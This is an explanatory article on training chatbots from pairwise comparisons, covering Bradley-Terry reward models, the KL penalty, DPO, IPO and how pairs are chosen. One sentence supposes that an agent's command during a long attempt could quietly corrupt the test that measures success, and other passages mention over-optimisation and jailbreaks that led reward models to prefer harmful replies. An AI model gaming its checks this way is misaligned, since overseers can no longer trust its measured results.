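# Training AI on comparisons and approval instead of absolute reward

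## Why trainers ask which answer is better

Training an AI system by trial and error requires a signal of how well each trial went. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies this kind of training, the signal is traditionally a number. For example, a program that plays Atari games collects points, and an algorithm adjusts the program until it collects more. Most of what people want from a chatbot has no built-in score. Nobody can write down a formula that separates a helpful reply from a merely fluent one, though most readers can tell the two apart. Developers therefore have a judge supply the signal, usually by asking only which of two outputs is better.

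### One chatbot and its parts

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord. The chatbot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its output. In practice, this is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and so to every possible reply. A *reward* is the number that training gives for one step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often counting later rewards for less (*discounting*). An episode could be a month of correspondence with the landlord, with a reward after every letter, but in chatbot training it is commonly a single reply. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used single-reply episodes to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. In each episode, the policy received a customer's prompt, wrote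 one response and got one reward, so the reward and the return were the same number.

The *overseer* is the person, group or AI system whose judgements supply the signal. Training consumes far more replies than any team could read, so developers fit a second network, the *reward model*, to a sample of the overseer's judgements. It gives any single reply a score, and training runs on those scores. But the reward model is reliable only for replies like the ones it learned from. To keep the policy near that territory, trainers charge it for moving away from a *reference policy*, which is the policy as it stood before preference training. Write x for the prompt, y for the reply, r for the reward model's score and π for the policy. Training then maximises the average of

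r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over the policy's own replies. β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy now produces a reply ten times as often as the reference policy did, the penalty lowers that reply's score by 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23.

### Why a mark out of ten is hard to give

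An overseer who marks a single reply out of ten is likely to judge it against the chatbot's usual replies. One reply to the tenant might explain how to write to the landlord and how to bring a small claim, but leave out the filing deadline. If the chatbot usually rambles, an eight seems fair. Once most of its replies mention the deadline, the same reply looks like a five.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this difficulty in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay from his AI control blog that appears on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. When he imagines rating an action between 0 and 1, his rating depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. "I often lack an absolute sense of how good an option is in isolation," he writes. He finds it much easier to choose between two options, because the second supplies that context.

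He considers three ways to rescue the absolute score. In one, the rater spreads scores over the whole scale, so that any two importantly different actions get clearly different numbers. The scores must then be sensitive enough to reward small improvements but consistent enough that a 0.62 means the same on Tuesday as it did on Monday, and these requirements conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that including the deadline is worth 0.02 on the scale, and that the rater's score for an unchanged reply varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. Someone who scores the replies separately must score each about 200 times before the difference amounts to two standard errors. A rater who sees both replies together can notice directly that one of them has the deadline.

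The second fix gives the evaluator unlimited time, enough to list the possible actions and work out by inspection what the system can do. Christiano accepts this in principle but rejects it for any real evaluation process. In the third, a critic reviews each action and makes a counterproposal, and the rater adjusts the score according to how good the counterproposal is. Comparison is a simpler version of that scheme in which the counterproposal is another sample from the same policy, so trainers don't need to train a separate critic. He expects comparison to help most early in training, when every output is bad and absolute scores would all be close to zero.

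Christiano also considers the possibility that judgements could run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce a circle, so in that case he proposes aiming for a minimax equilibrium, a mixture of outputs that no other mixture beats more than half the time.

### What the measurements add

Christiano based his argument on introspection, but others have since tested it. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings twice on the same criteria, once by rating them from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. They used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, to measure how closely the experts' rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, and the gap tended to be wider on the more subjective criteria. The experts made far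 more comparisons (45,900) than ratings (3,750), which could by itself make the rankings from comparisons more consistent. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements.

AI judges show a similar gap, though the evidence is thinner. In *QuRating* (2024), a study of how to select training text, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the writing style of a handful of documents. Its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.79 when it compared documents in pairs and at 0.61 when it graded them one at a time. The test covered only 45 pairs, and the model is now long out of date.

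Comparisons may make learning easier for the reward model as well as judging easier for people, at least when scores vary widely. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also ran a controlled test in which a program that knew the true reward replaced the person. On simulated robots, a reward model trained on this program's comparisons still did much better than one trained on its exact totals, probably because the totals varied so much in scale. On Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than a sign, neither method was consistently better.

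There are two reasons to be cautious about comparisons. First, comparisons alone rank answers on a scale with arbitrary units, and Zhao and colleagues needed the ratings to make that scale meaningful. Second, the format may change what people judge. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored replies from 1 to 7, first one at a time and later in pairs. Across 500 comparisons, the two sets of scores were inconsistent 58% of the time. *Peering Through Preferences* attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities in the two settings. The result does not show which setting better captures what people want, but it suggests that comparisons are not just a more accurate way to measure the same thing as individual ratings.

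### The standard pipeline

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good replies. It then takes four steps.

1. The policy writes two or more replies to the same prompt. For InstructGPT it wrote between four and nine.
2. An overseer says which is better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank the replies, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.
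3. Developers fit a reward model that scores the preferred reply above the other, usually under the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score, less the KL penalty.

People often disagree in step 2 about which reply is better. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while random guessing between two replies would produce agreement about half the time.

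Developers can then repeat the process with replies from the improved policy. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

### From robots to chatbots

Psychologists studied paired judgements long before anyone used them to train machines. *QuRating* traces the case for the reliability of such judgements to Thurstone in 1927. In reinforcement learning, early work with human teachers mostly used direct ratings or advice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates the comparative approach, preference-based reinforcement learning, to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. Those methods handled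 small problems, often with features the researchers had designed by hand.

Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. With 700 of these judgements, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human judgements, the system learned most of the games to some degree, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. The most telling demonstration was a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, even though nobody could have shown that robot how to move its joints and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward formula for the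 move.

Researchers then applied comparisons to language models, first on narrower tasks such as summarising, then on following instructions in general with InstructGPT. Contractors preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Part of the improvement came from an earlier stage, in which the model learned to imitate demonstrations written by contractors, and the comparison stage then produced a further gain. In these years researchers began calling the method "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, instead of preference-based learning.

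### Comparisons beside automatic checks

In 2025 and 2026, developers use comparisons alongside a second signal. Where a program can check the answer to a task, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests, they reward the policy for passing the check, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) explains that a verifier needs a reference answer for every prompt, while a reward model needs none and so can cover open-ended conversation. The two signals also use different scales. In experiments that mixed them, the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on these methods, says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that, as a rule of thumb, preferences are for questions with no right answer. He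 adds that when developers do collect preferences, almost all of them train on pairs and keep any ratings as supplementary data.

The judge in those pairs is now often a machine. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through a preference stage between imitation and reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of that stage's pairs, a rule counted a large model's reply as better than a small model's, without anyone comparing the two. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more covered conversations of several turns. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the reinforcement learning that followed combined verifiable rewards with a language model's judgments, across mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

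NVIDIA uses comparisons during reinforcement learning to train its Nemotron models. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge model compared every pair of replies to a prompt, reasoning about their strengths and weaknesses before ranking them. The recipe in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead compares each reply with a fixed one from Gemma 4, another company's model. NVIDIA used this method to train a chat specialist, then trained the final model using that specialist and others for reasoning, vision and software work. The chat specialist handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of this last step and 30% in the second.

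*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs from this pattern. DeepSeek also uses automatic checks where it can, but for everything else it has dropped the conventional reward model. Instead, the policy network judges outputs against written rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations. The claim that this performs better is DeepSeek's own. Still, the method is a serious alternative, because a good rubric partly provides a standard that stays fixed as the system improves, which Christiano's rater lacked. It is less clear how well anyone can write such a rubric for tact or clarity.

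### Two choices, not one

The phrase "comparisons instead of rewards" combines two decisions that a developer can make separately: whether the overseer compares answers or scores them, and how training uses that judgement. Suppose the chatbot now acts for the tenant over several weeks, sending letters and gathering documents. The overseer could give each letter its *approval*, a rating of how good the action seems rather than what it turns out to cause. Training could use that rating for that letter alone, as in Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents. Or training could add up the rewards until the case closes and credit the first letter with those that came later.

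| | Training uses each action's own rating | Training uses the sum of rewards over the episode |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gives a score | The overseer marks each proposed letter out of ten | A program plays Atari for points |
| The judge compares | The overseer picks the better of two proposed letters | Christiano and colleagues' robots: comparisons of clips yield predicted rewards, and the policy maximises their sum |

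Each InstructGPT episode was a single reply, so InstructGPT fits either column, and its success isn't evidence for one over the other. On longer tasks, trainers have to choose between them. The software and search specialist behind *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* trained on attempts of up to two hours each. In an attempt that long, a command that looks pointless when the system issues it can turn out to have made the attempt succeed, or to have quietly corrupted the test that measures success.

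## How comparisons become a score

A judge who compares two replies only picks the better one, but the reward model has to give each reply a number. Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. The same model can rank sports teams from their match results.

### The formula and its loss

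The model gives each reply a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often judges prefer one reply to the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, so if A wins three comparisons for every one it loses, r_A − r_B is ln 3, or about 1.10.

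The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. To fit it, developers take each comparison in which a judge preferred reply y_w to reply y_l, and adjust the network to lower

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice. Minimizing its average over the dataset is maximum likelihood estimation, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

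Each gradient step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the push is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), the probability the reward model had given to the opposite outcome. The push is 0.05 if the model already had the winner ahead by 3, 0.5 if it scored the two replies equally, and 0.95 if it had the winner behind by 3. When judges disagree about a pair, the pushes point in opposite directions and balance when the predicted probability that a reply wins matches the share of judges who preferred it. If that share is 75%, three pushes of 0.25 toward the reply cancel one push of 0.75 against it.

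### Three replies to the tenant

Suppose reply A tells the tenant how to write to the landlord, how to bring a small claim and when the filing deadline falls. Reply B leaves out the deadline, and reply C only explains the letter. Judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. Those are odds of three to one, so each gap in score is ln 3, and A is ahead of C by 2 ln 3, or ln 9. The model therefore predicts odds of nine to one that A beats C, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

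Suppose judges then compare A with C and prefer A only 75% of the time, not the predicted 90%. With eight comparisons, this could easily be luck, since a true rate of 90% would produce six wins or fewer about 19% of the time. With 100 comparisons, 75 wins would be five standard errors below the prediction, and the Bradley-Terry model would be wrong about these judges. This could happen if half the judges were experts who always know the right order and the other half clicked at random. Such a panel would pick the better reply 75% of the time however far apart the two replies were, whereas Bradley-Terry assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap widens. The model can also fail when judges want different things.

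The preferences in this example have a consistent order, A then B then C, but no set of scores fits them. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Scores can reproduce the preferences only if, for every three replies A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. With 90% for A over C, the total is ln 3 + ln 3 − ln 9, which is zero. With 75%, it is ln 3 + ln 3 − ln 3, which is 1.10. Wills and colleagues call this total the curl, and the average of its square over random triples the triangle-curl. They prove that a larger network can reduce other errors but not the error from a non-zero triangle-curl, because each reply still gets only a single score.

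How much this matters depends on what developers do with the scores. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores predict preference rates of 68%, 68% and 82%, while the judges' actual rate was 75% for each pair. The average loss rises only from 0.562 to 0.575. The scores still rank the three replies correctly, but the gaps between them are the wrong size.

### What the data fix and what they leave open

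Adding 5 to every reply's score doesn't change the gaps between scores, so it doesn't change any predictions. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero is. Judges normally compare replies to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. If the tenant's reply scores 4 and a limerick written for someone else scores 2, this doesn't show that the tenant's reply is better. Developers set the zero by convention, for instance by making the average score zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that when training uses a KL penalty, two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same best policy, so the convention is harmless.

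The scale is a more awkward problem. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the assumptions about judges that yield the formula. Each reply has a fixed true value, and each judge sees that value plus a personal error, then picks whichever reply looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with spread b, the probability that A wins is

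σ( (value of A − value of B) / b )

The comparisons reveal only the ratio of the difference in value to the size of the judges' errors. A small difference judged carefully can therefore produce the same data as a large difference judged carelessly. If the tenant's judges were in a hurry and their errors doubled in size, A would beat B 63% of the time instead of 75%, and the fitted gap would fall from 1.10 to 0.55, although neither reply had changed.

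The logistic shape is a modeling choice. Thurstone's older model assumes normally distributed errors instead. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, while Bradley-Terry predicts 90%. Developers would struggle to tell the two models apart with ordinary data. The assumption that errors have the same spread for every pair is much stronger, and the half-random panel violates it.

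### From scores to a policy

The policy that maximises the average score less the KL penalty has an exact formula. For one prompt, the objective is the average, over the policy's own replies, of

r(y) − β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

−β log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) ]

The expression under the fraction line is nearly a probability distribution over replies, except that it does not add up to 1. Dividing by its total, Z, turns it into one:

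π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π* are identical, so the best policy is π*. Its probabilities are the reference policy's, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

This formula shows why the scale matters. If three in four judges prefer reply A to reply B, the gap between their scores is ln 3. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of A over B by 3 to the power 10, or 59,049, so A almost completely replaces B. If the judges are hurried and their errors halve the gap, the factor falls to 3 to the power 5, or 243. Doubling β would have the same effect on the policy, and a developer can't tell from the data which of the two has happened.

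### Training the policy without a reward model

Reaching π* in practice is laborious. Z is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it, and developers approach π* by generating replies, scoring them and adjusting the policy over and over. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this, which they named *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). They start from the formula for π* and solve it for the score:

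r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both replies, so it cancels. What remains contains only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the two replies, and both are easy to compute. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

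−log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The policy now also serves as the reward model. A reply's implied score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Each training step makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other, and the change is largest when the implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate. DPO matched or beat the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at summarising and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It also didn't need the model to generate new replies during training.

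*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO and the longer route have the same best policy even when the preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, as long as best-fitting finite scores exist. The result assumes that the policy can take any form and that training reaches the optimum, and real training meets neither condition.

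DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies change relative to each other, and as Wills and colleagues point out, both can fall. Suppose the reference policy writes the preferred reply 20% of the time and the rejected one 10% of the time, and training changes these to 10% and 1%. The ratio rises from 2 to 10, which lowers the loss, but the policy now produces the preferred reply half as often, and the lost probability has gone to replies that no judge compared.

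*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a different main limitation, which is that DPO can learn only from preferences, while methods that take a score can also use automatic checks such as software tests. The overview also describes a later proposal to replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between how often the policy writes a reply and how often the reference model does, whereas the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. This makes the method provably robust to over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps raising its score after the score stops tracking quality.

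### When every judge agrees

If every judge prefers A to B, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, because the logistic function never reaches 100%. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and no finite gap minimizes it. With an infinite gap, the formula for π* gives a policy that never writes B, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach unanimity.

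True unanimity may be rare, but small samples often look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, five judges will all choose A about a third of the time. If developers collect only one judgement per pair, every pair in the dataset looks unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models avoid the worst of this problem because they fit the data imperfectly. Developers regularise them, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty still works. DPO skips the reward model and loses that accidental protection. Developers can still stop DPO training early, but then the stopping point limits how far the policy moves, and β no longer reliably does.

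Their remedy is *Identity Preference Optimization* (IPO), which changes what the policy maximises. They show that, when Bradley-Terry holds, both DPO and the standard pipeline maximise the average log-odds of winning, less the KL penalty. On a log-odds scale, raising a reply's chance of winning from 98% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO maximises the plain probability of winning instead. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no preference can outweigh the penalty without limit. For a single pair, let h be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the preferred reply over the other. IPO then minimises

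( h − 1/(2β) )²

IPO penalizes a pair for overshooting its target as much as for falling short. With β at 0.1, the target for h is 5, so even a unanimous preference multiplies the odds by only about 148. If judges prefer A 80% of the time, the conflicting labels average out to a target of 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. At the same β, the DPO optimum would multiply the odds by about a million at 80%, and without limit at 100%. A given β does not represent the same strength in the two methods, so IPO's ceiling matters more than the gap between these numbers.

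Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on problems with a handful of options. In one, they gave each method three options and one comparison of each pair, with one option winning both of its comparisons. DPO put all its probability on that option at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. DPO also drove the probability of any option that had never won to zero, which is worrying when most possible replies have hardly been tried. These examples establish the mechanism but not how much it harms a large language model, where training usually stops long before the optimum. The researchers left that test to later work.

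### How one comparison per reply can be enough

Reward modelling works with very few comparisons per reply, which may seem surprising. Sun and colleagues contrast it with public chatbot rankings, which also use Bradley-Terry. One ranking used 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each reply appears in exactly one comparison. Estimating a separate score for each of N competitors requires the number of comparisons to grow at least in proportion to N log N, but a preference dataset with N replies has only N/2 comparisons.

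The reward model works because it predicts each score from features of the text instead of estimating it separately. A judgement about one reply that mentions a deadline therefore also affects the scores of other replies that mention one. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way recovers the true gaps between scores as the data grow, if the true reward varies smoothly with the features and training gets close to the best possible fit. The gaps are hardest to recover where nearly all judges agree. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probability distorts the score gap about 25 times as much at 99% as it does at 50%.

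A reward model whose scores are accurate on average can still lead to a poor policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a simpler reward model, a weighted sum of d fixed features. Its error, measured in the directions the comparisons cover, shrinks roughly as the square root of d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring reply may pick one whose score is high only because the comparisons cover it poorly. They construct cases in which such a policy falls short of the best by at least 0.1 in true reward, however large n is. In the same setting, a policy that marks down poorly covered replies has a shortfall that shrinks at the square-root rate. They suggest that the regularisation used for InstructGPT can have the same effect, which gives the KL penalty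 a statistical justification.

InstructGPT splits a ranking of nine replies into 36 pairs. The scores fitted to these pairs still converge to the right values, but fitting the whole ranking at once would waste less information, because the pairs come from one judgement and are not independent.

Wills and colleagues drop the assumption that Bradley-Terry is true. Their bound on DPO's excess loss adds up three sources of error: a network too small to represent the best scores, too few comparisons, and the triangle-curl. Only the first two shrink with more computing power or more data. Wills and colleagues can also convert excess loss into a limit on how often the scores order a pair wrongly, but the limit is loose. For the tenant's three replies, where all the observed rates were 75%, it allows accuracy to fall short by about 16 percentage points, although the real shortfall is zero.

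### Which pairs to compare

If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly and data were unlimited, the choice of pairs would matter little, as long as chains of comparisons linked all the replies. When the model is wrong, the scores depend on which pairs judges compare. The table shows the best-fit scores for the tenant's three replies when judges prefer the better reply 75% of the time in every pair and only how often they compare A with C varies.

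| How often judges compare A with C | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: B beats C | Predicted: A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| As often as the other pairs | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| Almost always | 63% | 63% | 75% |

The judges behave identically in all three rows. The gap between A and C is twice as large in the top row as in the bottom one only because the developers sent the judges different pairs.

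Developers often build pairs by *best-of-N* sampling. They draw N replies to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst reply or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study what score a model learns from this data. To isolate the effect of sampling, they assume a judge who never errs. They first pair the best reply with a fresh random draw, because the learned score can then be found exactly. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that a reply appears as the best of N divided by the probability that it appears as a random draw. When each reply is rare, this is close to (N − 1) ln F plus a constant, where F is the share of the policy's replies that are no better than the one being scored.

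A reply's score therefore depends on N and on the reply's rank among the policy's own replies, not on how much better it is than the others. The gap in score between a reply at the 90th percentile and one at the median is about 0.59 when N is 2 and about 8.8 when N is 16. Although the replies and the judge are the same, the larger gap would move a policy trained with a fixed β much further from the reference.

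When the rejected reply comes from the same batch as the chosen one, as it normally does, the chosen reply is always the better of the two. This is the unanimity problem again, and the gaps between scores grow forever unless the scores are bounded. Pukdee and colleagues show that with bounded scores, the result approaches the one for independent draws as N increases.

A wide gap makes a ranking easier to learn, since a small error in the scores is less likely to reverse it. But a large N also narrows the range of comparisons. The winner is almost always a top reply, so the dataset contains many comparisons between top replies and others, but few between two middling replies. If developers always pair the best with the worst, the data come close to repeating one kind of comparison. Pukdee and colleagues show that gaps grow in proportion to N, while their measure of how well the comparisons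 cover other pairs can shrink exponentially.

The best N then depends on how many labelled pairs developers can afford. In synthetic data, large N did better when pairs were scarce. From about 8,000 pairs, N = 2 did as well or better, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On real prompts, with replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, large N again did better when pairs were scarce, but with more pairs small N matched it and did not surpass it. Using 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as using 8,192 pairs with N = 2, although the N = 2 option required only half as many generated replies. Developers paying human judges would prefer N = 16 because it needs fewer labels, while those with a cheap AI judge would prefer N = 2.

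Pukdee and colleagues also varied the pool of replies from which comparisons were drawn. Their theory implies that the gap between two replies' scores widens when more of the pool falls between them in quality. When the task was to tell harmful replies from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring replies to the pool raised accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Adding high-scoring replies also lowered accuracy on school mathematics, apparently because the model's answers were already good and the useful contrast was with plausible mistakes. These experiments treated an existing reward model's preferences as the true ones and measured the accuracy of the new reward model. Whether the gains carry over to a policy trained on the new reward model remains open.

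Sun and colleagues propose a more radical change: comparing replies to different prompts. Two answers from one chatbot to the same question are often close in quality, and judges make more mistakes on close pairs. Sun and colleagues prove, under fairly general assumptions, that mixing prompts widens the average difference in quality and so produces more correct labels. Mixing prompts would also link the separate zero points of the scores for different prompts. However, the proof depends on the assumption that a judge can compare a limerick with advice about a deposit on a common scale, which is the kind of absolute judgement that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

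### Whether the ranking would be enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put replies in the right order, so getting the gaps between scores right may be unnecessary. If a chatbot writes 16 replies and the system sends the one with the highest score, doubling the scores, cubing them or replacing them with ranks doesn't change which reply it sends. Accurate probabilities are harder to achieve than accurate order, so a developer who needs only the order can choose a simpler method.

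Sun and colleagues' method ignores which replies were compared with each other. It labels every reply as a winner or a loser and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from that reply alone. The classifier's log-odds are the score. Developers can therefore use any standard classifier, including decision trees, without the special structure that Bradley-Terry requires. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs and report that the classifiers are an effective alternative. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, the classifier's score estimates how often a reply would win against a random opponent. A good reply that faced only excellent ones would look worse than it is.

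The argument holds for picking the best of several finished replies, but not for training with a KL penalty. The best policy under that penalty depends on e^(r/β), so two reward models with the same ranking can produce very different policies. If A, B and C score 2.2, 1.1 and 0, and β is 1, the policy favours B over C by a factor of 3 relative to the reference. Lowering B's score to 0.1 keeps the order but reduces the factor to 1.1. IPO also avoids Bradley-Terry, but it uses the probabilities of winning directly, so it still depends on more than the order.

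A ranking is also not enough when training adds scores together. Suppose one plan for the tenant's case has two letters that score 1 each, and another has two letters that score 0 and 1.5. The first plan has the higher total, 2 against 1.5. Squaring the scores keeps the letters in the same order but changes the totals to 2 and 2.25, which puts the second plan ahead.

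## What a pairwise judgement leaves out

A judge who only picks a winner gives no direct information about how much better the winning reply is. This matters once training adds scores together or trades one prompt off against another, because the result then depends on whether the gap between two scores reflects that difference. Suppose 100 tenants compare two replies about deposits. Reply A is shorter because it omits the filing deadline, which reply B includes. Sixty tenants already know the deadline and would each gain 1 from the shorter reply. The other 40 would miss the deadline and each lose 5. If all the tenants pick the reply that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. But the total effect of sending everyone A instead of B is 60 × 1 − 40 × 5, or −140.

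A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores A above B by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58. If the 40 had lost only 0.1 each, the comparisons would have been identical, and A would have been the right choice.

This example adds up gains and losses across people, which not everyone accepts, but the problem also arises with a single judge. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider two chatbots, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Two developers could agree on the better reply to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any training algorithm would choose the same chatbot for both, and one developer would get the wrong one. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) reaches the related result that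 training on comparisons alone can leave a model significantly worse than it could be, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

Trade-offs like this occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The data gave no way to tell whether those were the right examples to sacrifice.

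### When choices reveal strength

More accurate judges can produce less useful data, because judges' mistakes can carry information about how much they care. Suppose the tenants make the logistic errors that Bradley-Terry assumes, so that someone who gains 1 from A picks it 73% of the time and someone who loses 5 picks it less than 1% of the time. A now wins only 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. But if the tenants judge more carefully and their errors are a third of the size, those who gain from A pick it 95% of the time. A then wins 57% of the comparisons, and the reward model wrongly scores it higher again.

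The problem arises because the logistic function is curved. If each unit of gain instead raised the chance of picking A by 10 percentage points, A's win rate would be 50% plus 10 points times the average gain of −1.4, which is 36%. Developers could then calculate the average gain from the win rate. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how training combines people's judgements, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that this works only when the relationship between gain and the chance of picking A is a straight line. With any curve, two populations can produce the same win rate but have different average gains, even with only two replies and unlimited data.

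Repeated choices by one person would be more informative. If that person's errors followed Bradley-Terry, enough repetitions would reveal the gaps between their utilities. But preference datasets seldom contain repetitions, and Whitfill and Slocum doubt that the errors reflect how much a difference matters anyway. Nearly everyone would choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Bradley-Terry therefore gives both improvements the same large gap, even though the spelling mistake matters much less and is just easy to notice.

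### Why one reply won

A win also doesn't show whether either reply was good. If both replies to the tenant cite a law that doesn't exist, the judge may pick the one with the clearer letter, and the dataset records the same win as it would for two excellent replies. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt, so a developer can't use them to set a cutoff below which the chatbot should refer the tenant to a lawyer.

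A pairwise judgement also leaves out the judge's reason. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as the judge's income, the day of the week or the instructions the judge was following.

Researchers trained three reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels show which reply is more helpful and honest and the other half show which is less harmful. One model was trained on each half and the third on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance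 at identifying the more helpful reply to an ordinary prompt. The combined model identified it 68% of the time and scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of the jailbreaks.

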